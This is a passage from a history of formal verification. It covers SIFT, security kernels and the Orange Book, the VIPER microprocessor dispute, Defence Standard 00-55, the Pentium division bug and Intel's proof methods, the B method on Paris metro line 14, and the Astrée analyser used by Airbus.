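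SRI had used a tool called STP to prove that a SIFT system in a safe state would run its scheduled tasks, give them correct inputs and mask processor faults in their results. It had also proved properties of some Pascal procedures, but in a tidied-up version of the program rather than the one running on the delivered machine. SRI had made little progress on the parts written in machine-level code. It had not mechanically verified reconfiguration, clock synchronisation or the method for reaching agreement when a processor sent conflicting values, though there was a hand proof for clock synchronisation. SRI also assumed that the Pascal compiler and the processors worked correctly. It had not connected the proof to the model that predicted failure rates, so the proof did not establish the one-in-a-billion figure.

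The panel also found mistakes in the specifications. Three of SRI's axioms for ordinary mathematical ideas, such as the equality of two sequences, were inconsistent or did not mean what SRI intended. One reviewer noted that a panel of experts had needed a day and a half to understand the top level, which was supposed to be the easy part. After the meeting, SRI wrote out the mathematical basis of its method and discovered that the top level put no limits on the schedule, which implied that SIFT could run all its tasks at once.

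The work did improve the computer. SRI found four design faults that required changes to the implementation, and its researchers could not think of any test that would have exposed them. They also found so many small errors in the specifications that they no longer trusted proofs that a machine had not checked. One reviewer wrote that there was "no real alternative" to formal verification for this level of reliability, but saw it as an independent way of finding errors, not as a guarantee.

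SRI replied that the project was meant to advance verification research, not to prove SIFT correct. This reply is partly fair, since the contract asked only for a proof of the design. But SRI acknowledged that it had also aimed to verify the running code and had started the final proof late in the project. SRI wrote in the abstract of its contract report, *Investigation, Development, and Evaluation of Performance Proving for Fault-tolerant Computers*, that it had verified SIFT "in part". Anyone who judged the field's progress from the journal article would have been too optimistic, as several specialists on the panel discovered. Britain later had a similar dispute over VIPER, a microprocessor sold as proved correct.

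### A mathematical definition of security

A security kernel also needed a specification. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the most influential one in the 1970s at MITRE, a non-profit that advised the Air Force. Their model had two main rules. First, users could not read files above their clearance, so someone cleared for secret files could not open a top-secret one. Second, a program that was reading a secret file could not write to an unclassified one. The second rule defended against a "Trojan horse", a program that does something useful while quietly copying secrets to where an enemy can read them.

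Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change obeys the rules, it stays secure. The proof uses the same reasoning as a loop invariant. Their result made the problem look manageable, because a kernel would have to check only one change at a time.

The rules were too simple for real systems. A printing program must read top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to ordinary printers, which breaks the second rule. Designers had to exempt such programs and then show separately that they would not leak anything.

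Programs could also communicate without breaking either rule. Suppose a top-secret program and an unclassified one share an unclassified file, and the system forbids writing to a file while another program is reading it. The top-secret program can send a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the other program learns which by trying to write. Researchers called this a covert channel. They could not remove every such channel without making the system too slow, so they settled for limiting how fast information could leak. Schell's "penetration-proof" kernel was therefore secure only against attacks that could be described in the model.

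In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a system that responded to any request by reducing every file and user to the lowest security level. He argued that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still applied to it. Whether this refuted their model remained controversial, but the example closely resembles the programs in Gerhart's "absurd program test".

Early attempts to verify whole kernels or operating systems went slowly. SRI began work in 1973 on a Provably Secure Operating System and wrote a 400-page formal specification. By 1980 its researchers were suggesting the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and said it could finish with enough resources, but it never did. Autodin II, a planned military data network, ran two and a half years late after problems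 that included a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification". The Defense Department cancelled it in 1982.

Funding was also unsteady. The Air Force's main kernel project ended in 1976 for lack of money. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, stepped in and by the late 1970s was supporting at least four other projects.

### The Orange Book and class A1

In the late 1970s the Defense Department changed its approach. It would publish security standards, and companies would build products to meet them at their own expense. A new centre at the NSA would then evaluate the results. The department published the standards in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which everyone called the Orange Book. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counted the evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products:

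| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who can read their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control over access, and records of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Use of an approved verification tool to show that it fits | 4 |

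Even A1 required companies to show only that a formal specification of the design obeyed the security model, not to prove anything about the program itself. Drafts of the Orange Book had included a higher class, A2, for systems with verified code, but the final version mentioned this only as a future possibility.

The reason was the amount of labor required. One of the few completed code proofs covered a program of just over 4,000 lines, and trained specialists had verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would take between 33 and 100 person-years to verify. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills.

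Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called it a "travesty" to prove a design without proving the code. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the specification and another wrote the code. Peter Neumann, who worked on SRI's operating system, replied that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole product, its maker would be selling a later version. He thought the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in designs.

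SIFT's four design faults support Neumann's argument, but the experience of the System Development Corporation, one of the Autodin II contractors, supports Boyer and Moore's. Its mathematicians and programmers worked separately, the programmers finished first, and the mathematicians ended up writing the formal specification from the code. A proof produced this way can still reveal flaws, but it is weak evidence that the program matches the design.

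### SCOMP and the VAX security kernel

The computer company Honeywell built the first system to reach A1, the Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). It had begun as part of the Air Force project that collapsed in 1976, but ARPA kept SCOMP going. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and another 10,000 lines of trusted software ran outside it. The verification tools were slow and could not handle all of the specification, so Honeywell's staff did much tedious analysis by hand.

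MacKenzie and Pottinger date the A1 rating to 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than thirty of the original version and never broke even on it. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5 percent to the market available at B3, the class below. Honeywell decided to do no more formal work.

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was more ambitious. Its VAX machines were widely used, and it wanted customers to keep their existing software. It therefore designed a kernel that divided one VAX into several virtual machines that each behaved like a separate computer. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, explains that each virtual machine could run one of DEC's standard operating systems while the kernel controlled what the machines shared.

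DEC conceived the project in 1981, had a research prototype running by 1984 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. DEC kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory to guard against sabotage. The trials went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating. DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990, before putting it on sale.

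### Why the products failed

Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, said he cancelled the VAX kernel because too few customers would buy it. He was defending his own decision, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) later reviewed the project's technical lessons, including those about verification.

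Other companies' experience supports Lipner's explanation. SCOMP passed its evaluation but hardly sold. IBM built a version of the Xenix operating system for class B2, which did not require a design proof, then stopped marketing it and gave it to a consulting firm. Demand for high security was evidently weak even without the expense of a proof.

This was partly because the government did not buy what it had asked for. A Honeywell manager recalled that agencies would request bids with strong security requirements and then waive or weaken them. Commercial customers had different needs. Banks worried more about people altering records than reading them, and had no equivalent of military clearances.

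Export rules reduced the market further. The US State Department controlled foreign sales of operating systems in the top two classes, so a company could lose customers by earning a higher rating. DEC's developers expected the controls to obstruct many sales, even to NATO allies.

The VAX kernel also lacked features that users wanted. To finish sooner, DEC had left out support for Ethernet, by then a common way to connect computers. By 1989 the VAX models the kernel ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. DEC planned to fix these problems but did not think sales would ever repay the cost.

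The proof effort probably did not delay the product directly. DEC never finished the formal specification, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long, and never tied its formal work closely to the programming. But the specification and the other demands of A1 took up skilled people's time on a project that was already slow.

The prospect of a long evaluation also made investing in such systems riskier. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, went through five years of detailed evaluation before receiving its A1 rating in 1991. Companies and evaluators argued at length about what the Orange Book meant, and the evaluators demanded design documents even for modest systems. A slow evaluation result did not end DEC's kernel, however, because the company gave up on it before it had a rating.

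These problems reinforced each other. Secure products took so long to build and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date when they appeared. Buyers chose ordinary products instead, and low sales kept the price of secure ones high. Peters's estimate of a 10 percent premium had covered only the cost of the control program, not the delay or the missing features. Anyone forecasting in 1983 whether verified systems would succeed would have needed to predict what customers would buy as well as progress in proof.

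### What survived

Lipner concluded that the Orange Book had done more harm than good, because it had drawn researchers and companies into work that customers did not value. He acknowledged that it had made companies more aware of security and that most major ones had their operating systems evaluated at C2, but he left open whether they would have added the required features anyway. A descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014.

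The funding also paid for tools. EDP Analyzer (1979) reported that SRI was using its Hierarchical Development Methodology for three secure operating systems and a flight-control system. The NSA's centre later approved the methodology as one of three sets of tools for A1. But SRI stopped using it on SIFT because it could not properly describe processors working at the same time, and built STP instead. The Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation provided most of the money for Boyer and Moore's theorem prover, and NASA paid to extend it to negative numbers.

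Government approval could even hold a tool back. Developers had to convert approved tools to run on the evaluation centre's large shared computer, just as other users were moving to smaller machines. The tools then became subject to export controls. Stephen Walker, the Defense Department official who had championed commercial evaluation, complained that this was killing the technology it was supposed to promote.

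The trained people may have been the more lasting result. After its trouble with Autodin II, the System Development Corporation taught Blacker's programmers the formal notation and had its proof specialists review the code. This helped the team catch problems early, although they still wrote and proved their specifications about three times before getting the level of detail right. They also left the encryption functions out of the proof because including them was beyond the state of the art.

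Ricky Butler, who had supervised the SIFT contract for NASA, later compiled NASA (1990), the proceedings of the agency's formal methods workshop. At the second workshop, recorded in NASA (1992), aerospace engineers and officials from the Federal Aviation Administration saw demonstrations of verification tools.

The original aim of verifying a kernel's code took much longer to achieve. Heiser and Elphinstone describe seL4 as the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. The Defense Department's research agency later helped fund work on seL4. Neumann also returned to secure system design. *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) announced his new joint project with a Cambridge colleague to build a high-assurance system, thirty years after SRI's report on its "potentially secure" one.

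## VIPER, the microprocessor sold as proved correct

Britain's Ministry of Defence developed the VIPER microprocessor for systems in which a computer fault could kill people, and several companies advertised it as proved correct. It became the subject of a dispute similar to the one over SIFT, but while the SIFT dispute stayed mostly among specialists, this one reached the newspapers, Parliament and the High Court.

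The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), the ministry's electronics laboratory at Malvern, had worked on software analysis for years before turning to hardware in 1983. John Cullyer led a team of three with John Kershaw and Clive Pygott. Official opinion was moving towards proof as well, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), and in 1986 a Cabinet Office advisory council suggested that proof should eventually become mandatory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

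The team kept VIPER simple so that they could reason about it. It had few registers (the small stores inside a processor) and few instructions, and outside devices could not interrupt a running program. It stopped if it met an illegal instruction, an unexpected arithmetic overflow or memory that failed to respond in time. A later version, VIPER 1A, could run in pairs that halted if their results differed. Pairing, like SIFT's voting, did not protect against a design mistake that all the processors shared, so the team wanted a proof that the design was correct.

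### Four descriptions of one chip

At the time, nobody could prove directly that thousands of logic gates met a specification of the whole processor, so RSRE described VIPER at four levels and planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above it.

| Level | What it describes | Link to a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | How each instruction changes the memory and registers | None needed |
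| Major-state machine | The main steps in carrying out an instruction, such as fetching it | Complete machine-checked proof |
| Block model | The chip's main components and their connections | Unfinished machine-checked proof, direct to the top level |
| Gates | The logic circuits, in enough detail to make the chip | Simulation and informal argument |

Cullyer proved the first link on paper in three weeks. RSRE then paid Cambridge University to check the upper levels by machine. Avra Cohn's version in the proof assistant HOL took six months and more than a million inference steps, and it showed that Cullyer's proof was wrong. In the major-state description, for example, the test for illegal instructions was applied to the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. Cohn corrected the description and completed the proof, which she reported in *A proof of correctness of the Viper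 microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987).

This proof covered the order of events but not the arithmetic. Both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not depend on what the unit computed, so it would have held even if the unit subtracted when it should have added.

The block model did include the arithmetic. RSRE had specified the model partly in logic and partly in a diagram, and Cohn had to combine the two, sometimes guessing from the names of the lines. In her first attempt she swapped two lines, and she noticed only later, during an unsystematic inspection. She then derived what the block model would do for every type of instruction, in a partial proof of more than seven million steps. She still had to show that these results matched the top level.

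Some of the remaining gaps were small, as addition shows. The top level extended two 32-bit numbers by one digit each, added them and kept the lowest 32 digits of the sum. The block model added them without the extra digits and also kept the lowest 32. These results must agree, just as the last two digits of a decimal sum depend only on the last two digits of the numbers added. But proving this in HOL required a theory of binary digits that nobody had yet developed. For other instructions the match was much less obvious. Cohn stopped in May 1988, short of resources and doubting that the remaining work had much research value. RSRE's designers read through her results and found no obvious errors.

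For the last link, Pygott compared simulations of the gates and the block model. He used a method called intelligent exhaustion, which reduces the number of tests by leaving some inputs unknown. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the others are, so one test covers every combination of the others. A 32-input AND gate therefore needs 33 tests, one for each input at 0 and one for all inputs at 1, instead of more than four billion.

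The method is as good as a proof if the tests cover every case. RSRE used more than 6,000 test patterns but never proved that these covered every case. The arithmetic unit was too large to test whole, so the team tested it in eight slices of four bits and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic joining them. The simulations also used a different language from Cohn's proofs, and people had translated between the two by hand.

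Even so, intelligent exhaustion found errors in the early circuit designs that Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. The errors Cohn found were in the abstract descriptions, not in the chips. Intelligent exhaustion, the least formal part of the work, therefore probably improved the hardware most. RSRE repeated this stage in August 1989 with a newer tool that depended less on human care. According to Kershaw, it confirmed the design except for the circuits that compared paired chips, which had too many inputs to check.

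### Cohn's paper and the NASA review

Cohn, who had done most of the formal proof, published the fullest account of its limits in 1989. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she wrote that a proof connects two models, so the specification can still differ from what was intended, and the model of the hardware can still differ from the physical chip. Her point about the chip is close to Fetzer's argument, and it would apply to VIPER even if every link in the proof had been complete.

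Better organisation could have reduced the other problems she criticised. Manufacturers were already building the first chips when she began, and they seemed to be working from different design documents. An error in her models might therefore not exist in the chip, and vice versa. The top-level specification also left out what happened when an operator reset VIPER or when its memory failed to respond, so no proof against it could show that these safety features worked.

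Cohn wanted anyone who called a device "verified" to say at what level, under what assumptions and for which behaviours it had been verified. She said she was not an expert in reliability, but guessed that a chip verified only at an abstract level was not yet significantly safer than any other chip in very hazardous uses. This was a severe judgement on VIPER, which was intended for such uses, though she presented it as a reason for more research.

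NASA meanwhile commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They accepted Cohn's first proof but noted that it did not connect with any of the others, because her second attempt had bypassed the major-state machine.

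They also found a gap in the specification of arithmetic. A row of 32 ones can stand for 4,294,967,295 or, in the usual notation for signed numbers, for −1. VIPER's top level described how to manipulate the digits but did not define which numbers they represented. A programmer could not use it to prove that a program correctly added two signed numbers, or that the processor would signal an overflow exactly when the answer was too large.

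Hunt had designed and verified a microprocessor of his own, so he was not a disinterested judge. But Cohn had independently reached much the same conclusion, and Cullyer, who had by then left RSRE, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft. In a foreword to the final report, Kershaw acknowledged that the proof was incomplete in several areas of arithmetic. Brock and Hunt also credited the team with specifying VIPER's behaviour more thoroughly than was usual in engineering practice.

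### From research paper to sales brochure

At the end of 1986, the RSRE team opened its main paper on VIPER by saying it had used formal methods "to prove that gate-level realizations conform to this top-level specification". MacKenzie points out that later in the paper the team made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. Cohn's reports had similar qualifications. The first was subtitled "the first level", and in the second, *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988), she described the proof as "partially completed".

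The sales literature left these qualifications out. In December 1987 Charter Technologies, a small company in Worcester, advertised VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market with a mathematical specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". The same claim appeared on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE in September 1988, four months after Cohn's second report, so it did not come only from salespeople. The press went further. *The Engineer* reported that mathematicians' methods had proved VIPER free of design faults, *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip", and *Electronics Weekly* called it "failsafe".

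The claim became slightly stronger at each step. The brochure dropped the warning that the proof was unfinished and applied the claim to the chip itself rather than its gate-level design. Calling the chip "free of design faults" also assumed that the specification was right, and calling it "failsafe" suggested that even a broken chip would do no harm. Nobody had to lie for this to happen, since a reader who stopped after the opening of RSRE's paper would have seen only the unqualified claim. MacKenzie has elsewhere used the term "certainty trough" for the tendency of a technology's users to trust it more than its makers do.

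The stronger claim still appears in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020), which lists VIPER among RSRE's "provably secure hardware systems", although a footnote directs readers to the chapter on VIPER in MacKenzie's later book *Mechanizing Proof*. The phrase overstates the proof and also replaces safety, the project's main aim, with security.

### Charter's lawsuit

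Charter had obtained its licence in January 1988 and said it did not see Cohn's second report until mid-1989. That September, its managing director met Cullyer at a seminar and learned of the coming NASA review.

Customers were also worried. A *Computer Weekly* article of July 1990, which Windley (1990) passed on to HOL users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, reported that Teknis, an Australian company building a control system for railway crossings around VIPER, was threatening legal action. Teknis wanted assurances that the chip lived up to the claims. The ministry replied that the issue was "a matter of interpretation of the words". Marconi, which was making prototype chips, had no commercial orders and was holding back until the ministry answered its questions.

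Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, which might have required a judge to decide what counts as a mathematical proof, but Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear it.

In May 1991 a defence minister, Kenneth Carlisle, told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER had been proved correct. He said this should not undermine the achievement, because the ministry had used the best methods available and nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991). MacKenzie also treats the case partly as a dispute over the meaning of proof, since most published mathematics is not fully formal either.

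That defence covers only some of the gaps. A mathematician might accept an informal argument that two ways of adding give the same answer. But even an informal proof by cases has to cover all the cases, and RSRE had not shown that its 6,000 tests did. According to Cohn, VIPER's designers themselves had understood verification to mean a complete formal proof in an explicit logic, and the advertised proof did not meet that standard.

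The chip may well have been very good. Carlisle said its documentation and testing were more rigorous than those of any other microprocessor on sale, and the critics did not identify a fault in it. It is hard to say how much the false claim cost Charter, because many potential users found VIPER too slow and simple, or preferred familiar processors whose bugs they already knew. Government policy also prevented the ministry from requiring its contractors to use VIPER. By the time of the lawsuit only one defence project had adopted it, and Carlisle said no safety-critical system under the ministry's control was using it.

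### Defence Standard 00-55

While it was defending its claims about VIPER, the ministry began to demand formal methods from its suppliers. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft standard, published the next month, required companies to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it.

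On 5 April 1991, three months after Charter sued, the ministry went ahead and issued the interim version of Defence Standard 00-55. Bradley (1993) described the standard in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* as mandating formal methods in a large and influential part of British industry, though it allowed exceptions.

Peter Amey, an engineer who attended the launch at RSRE, recalled industry representatives queuing up to say that the standard could not work and that nobody should try it. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) blamed company experts who did not want new methods to threaten their status. He offered no evidence for this motive, and companies had a simpler reason to object, because few employed people who could do the work.

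The first real test was SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. The ministry made the interim standard mandatory for the project. The software company Praxis wrote the specification in a mathematical notation called Z and the program in SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada designed for analysis. Praxis then proved that the program matched the specification, but did not prove that every part would finish running.

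Proof removed more errors per hour of work than testing individual parts of the program, and Amey knew of no errors during sea trials or early use. Acceptance tests revealed a few problems outside the formal model. For example, Z could not express the requirement that SHOLIS keep working while someone replaced its circuit boards.

SHOLIS is good evidence against the claim that the standard was unworkable, but weaker evidence that ordinary contractors could have followed it at a reasonable cost. Amey worked for Praxis, which specialised in these methods. Jones and Thomas, one of whom co-founded Praxis, call the company's way of using them "unusual if not unique".

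The full version, the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), kept the requirement for formal methods. The ministry later moved away from that requirement. In December 2004 it revised a companion standard, 00-56, which *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) describes as goal-based, meaning that a supplier has to show that a system is safe but can choose how. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005.

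The ministry expected 00-56 to guide suppliers on software as well, but several attempts to provide that guidance failed. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry brought it back in 2014 with a broader title covering "programmable elements" and has since revised it. Jones and Thomas say that the third issue recommended civil standards instead of containing its own requirement for proof. One of these, IEC 61508, recommends formal methods for the most critical software but does not require them, and large European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to change that.

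Some buyers resisted strong evidence even when a supplier could provide it. Thomas attended a meeting at Britain's air traffic control company about a new system for which Praxis's successor was offering formal proofs. Someone objected that if the company gave such proofs to its regulator, the regulator might always ask for them in future.

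## Chips, trains and aircraft: where proof became routine

Some companies adopted proof and kept using it. Intel applied it to processor arithmetic, the builders of a driverless Paris metro line to train control, and Airbus to flight-control software. Each chose to prove a limited property rather than the correctness of a whole system, and found ways to make the work practical on later products.

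### The Pentium division bug

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a form like scientific notation. A 1985 standard requires basic operations on these numbers to be accurate to the last binary digit, but division on Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, was occasionally far less accurate.

Shirriff (2024) explains in *Intel's $475 million error* that the chip took each digit of a quotient from a lookup table and could correct a slightly wrong digit at the next step. The same method works in decimal. Suppose we divide 870 by 30 and guess 3 as the first digit instead of 2. That leaves 87 − 90 = −3, or −30 after bringing down the 0. A second digit of −1 then reduces the remainder to zero, and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29.

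The Pentium divided in base 4, using a table to choose each digit of the quotient from −2 to 2. Like Hoare's division program, its method depends on an invariant: before each step, the remainder must be no more than 8/3 times the divisor, ignoring signs. Suppose the remainder is 2.6 times the divisor. Choosing the digit 2 leaves 0.6 times the divisor, and moving to the next place multiplies this by 4, giving 2.4, which is within the limit. Choosing 0 would give 10.4, which is too large for the later digits to correct. Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 where they should have held 2.

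Only about one random division in 9 billion reached one of these entries, and the error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, but it could be larger. For 4,195,835 / 3,145,727, a faulty Pentium gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Intel's testers found the bug in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers and told computer magazines and other contacts. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million.

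Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy five table entries into the chip. Shirriff examined the circuits under a microscope and found 16 entries missing, though 11 of the omissions were harmless. All 16 lay along one boundary of the table, which suggests that someone had used the wrong formula for that boundary. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, gave a different account. It is probably wrong, because it says the table came from the previous processor, which did not have one. In his account, engineers shrank the table, relied on a faulty proof that this was safe, and so persuaded the testers to check it less. If true, this would be a striking example of the "Titanic effect".

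The table was small enough for a computer to check completely. Edelman (1996) describes a method by Bryant that tests whether the remainders stay within their limits for every entry. Edelman considered the bug easy to make and hard to catch. Ordinary testing was poorly suited to finding it because engineers had no reason to test a table entry they believed could never be reached.

### How proof entered Intel's designs

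Intel's researchers demonstrated a form of model checking for arithmetic in mid-1995. A model checker is a program that checks a property in every state a design can reach. According to *Chips with Confidence*, a presentation on Intel's tools, the researchers first applied the method to parts of the floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, the Pentium's successor. By 1998 they had verified the complete unit, using a theorem prover to check that the results for the parts together implied a result for the whole. Intel began using the technology in production in 1999.

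Other work relied more on theorem provers. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) reports that Harrison verified division for Intel in HOL Light, a relative of the proof assistant Cohn had used on VIPER. Russinoff verified arithmetic units at AMD in ACL2, a successor to Boyer and Moore's theorem prover.

Intel's main method became symbolic simulation. Ordinary simulation feeds 0s and 1s into a model of the circuit, so each run covers one case, while symbolic simulation feeds in variables. If the inputs of an AND gate are a and b, its output is the formula "a and b", which the next gate takes as its input. The tool then compares each output's formula with the one in the specification. If they always agree, the circuit is right for every input. Engineers can also leave some values unknown to keep the formulas small, as VIPER's team did with intelligent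 exhaustion.

The formulas for multiplication and division grow too large for this, so engineers divide those operations into stages and prove each one. The method was still practical enough for Intel to use throughout the development of the Pentium 4, which went on sale in 2000. The verifiers produced more than 10,000 proofs and found over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs recorded before manufacture. They thought every other check before manufacture would have missed about 20 of these. One of the 20, in multiplication, would have affected about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of numbers. Intel's engineers believed it could have led to another recall.

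### Replacing tests on the Core i7

Intel usually added proof to a full programme of testing. In 2009 Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues reported in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that they had instead made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the chip that does the calculations. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the processor breaks a program's instructions. For each one, the team proved that the result matched a formal specification for every possible input.

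Testing could not have come close to this coverage. An operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, and all the simulation Intel could run before manufacture was equivalent to a few minutes of running a real chip.

The team dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and generate random inputs until they have reached most of them. It kept early basic tests, a moderate number of stress tests and simulations of the whole chip. The proofs took about twenty person-years. The team was about as large as a normal testing team, or slightly larger, so the benefit was better coverage rather than lower labour costs.

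Three bugs in the cluster reached the manufactured chip and needed fixing before it went on sale. This was the lowest number for any cluster, though the comparison is not quite fair because other clusters did different work, such as managing memory. Simulations of the whole chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues traced three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to proofs that were not ready in time. In one case, the circuit and its specification both reused material from an earlier chip and lacked an intended change, so they matched but were both wrong.

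The proofs also relied on assumptions about what the rest of the chip would send to the cluster. The team automatically translated these into checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, and found that many of the assumptions needed correction. This is a practical way to reduce the model gap, though simulation covers only some of the situations in which an assumption might fail.

A processor that computes correct results can still leak data. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read secrets through side effects of a processor's work. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used symbolic simulation in a new way and found previously unknown potential data leaks in the execution cluster. The earlier proofs had checked whether each microinstruction gave the right answer, which does little to show what else it might reveal. The designers of security kernels had run into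 a similar problem with covert channels.

Intel still relies on the method. In *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*, Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022) wrote that it had been the main form of formal verification for Intel's Core execution engines for more than twenty years. Formal methods have spread more slowly elsewhere, including in other parts of Intel. In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues (2022) were still asking why so few graphics hardware designers used them.

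Routine proof of arithmetic has not made whole chips reliable at the first attempt. Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, surveyed 604 people on chip projects for its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) and found that verification took about half of project time. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of those designing custom chips said their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Foster does not blame the decline on any single cause, but the survey suggests that more of the risk now comes from interactions between hardware, software, power and security, which are harder to specify than division.

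### Paris metro line 14

French railway engineers first tried proof on SACEM, a train-control system, after its program had been written. They wrote a formal specification, attempted the proofs and found about twenty errors in the design and code. The system entered service a year late. For line 14, a driverless metro line that opened in October 1998, they chose to develop the safety-critical software and its proof together, as Dijkstra had recommended.

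They used the B method, created by Jean-Raymond Abrial. In a process called refinement, a developer starts with an abstract model of what the software must do, then replaces it in steps with more detailed models until the last one is close to ordinary code. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, the statements that someone must prove to show the new model is consistent with the previous one.

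In a much simplified example, the abstract model contains two sets of track sections, those that a train occupies and those that another train has permission to enter. The invariant is that no section belongs to both sets. An operation that gives permission to enter a section may run only if the section is unoccupied. The proof obligation is to show that if the sets do not overlap before the operation, they do not overlap after it.

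The next model might replace each set with a list of true or false values, one for each section. To link the two models, the developer states that an entry is true exactly when its section belongs to the set. The new proof obligations require every change to the lists to match a change that the abstract model allows. Once the developer has proved them, the safety property also holds for the detailed program, without a separate proof.

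Behm and colleagues (1999) reported the results for line 14 in *Météor*. The developers wrote about 115,000 lines of B, from which they produced 86,000 lines of Ada. The tools automatically proved about 92 percent of the 27,800 proof obligations, and people guided the proofs of the rest, more than 2,000. Behm and colleagues said that neither later testing nor the first months of service had revealed a fault in the proved software.

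This is impressive evidence, though less than a year of service was a short trial. The figures do not support McCarthy's hope that specifications would be much shorter than programs. The 115,000 lines of B include detailed models as well as abstract ones, so they do not measure the specification alone, but the developers had to write more B than the Ada produced from it.

The proofs covered sequential code that ran without interruption. They left out real-time behaviour and the basic software underneath, and could not show that the abstract model described a safe railway. Abrial later complained in *Formal Methods* that industrial requirements documents were usually either almost nonexistent or far too wordy, and that someone had to rewrite them before modelling could begin.

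The main saving was in testing. The developers of a later automatic shuttle at Roissy airport used the process created for line 14 and did no unit tests (tests of individual parts of a program). Their presentation, *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), lists controlling the cost of a large project as one of their aims. This reuse is better evidence of the process's commercial value than a single success would be.

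### Astrée and Airbus

Airbus had no formal specifications for its flight-control software and, according to Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*, could not hire highly educated experts to run a verification tool or investigate large numbers of false alarms. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing the Astrée analyser in 2001. It tries to prove that a C program cannot cause a run-time error, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. Airbus did not need to supply a specification for this, because the definition of C and the limits of the machine already provide most of it.

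Astrée uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The analyser replaces the exact values of variables with simpler descriptions that include every value they could have. The simplest is an interval. Suppose X and Y can each be any whole number from 0 to 10. Then X + Y + 5 must lie between 5 and 25. This interval does not contain 0, so dividing by X + Y + 5 is safe, and the analyser has proved this without trying all 121 combinations.

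Now suppose that the program sets Y equal to X and then divides by X − Y + 5. The divisor is always 5. But an analyser that records only the two intervals calculates that X − Y lies between −10 and 10, so the divisor lies between −5 and 15. Because this interval contains 0, the analyser raises a false alarm. It can avoid the alarm by also recording how X and Y are related, which takes more time and memory.

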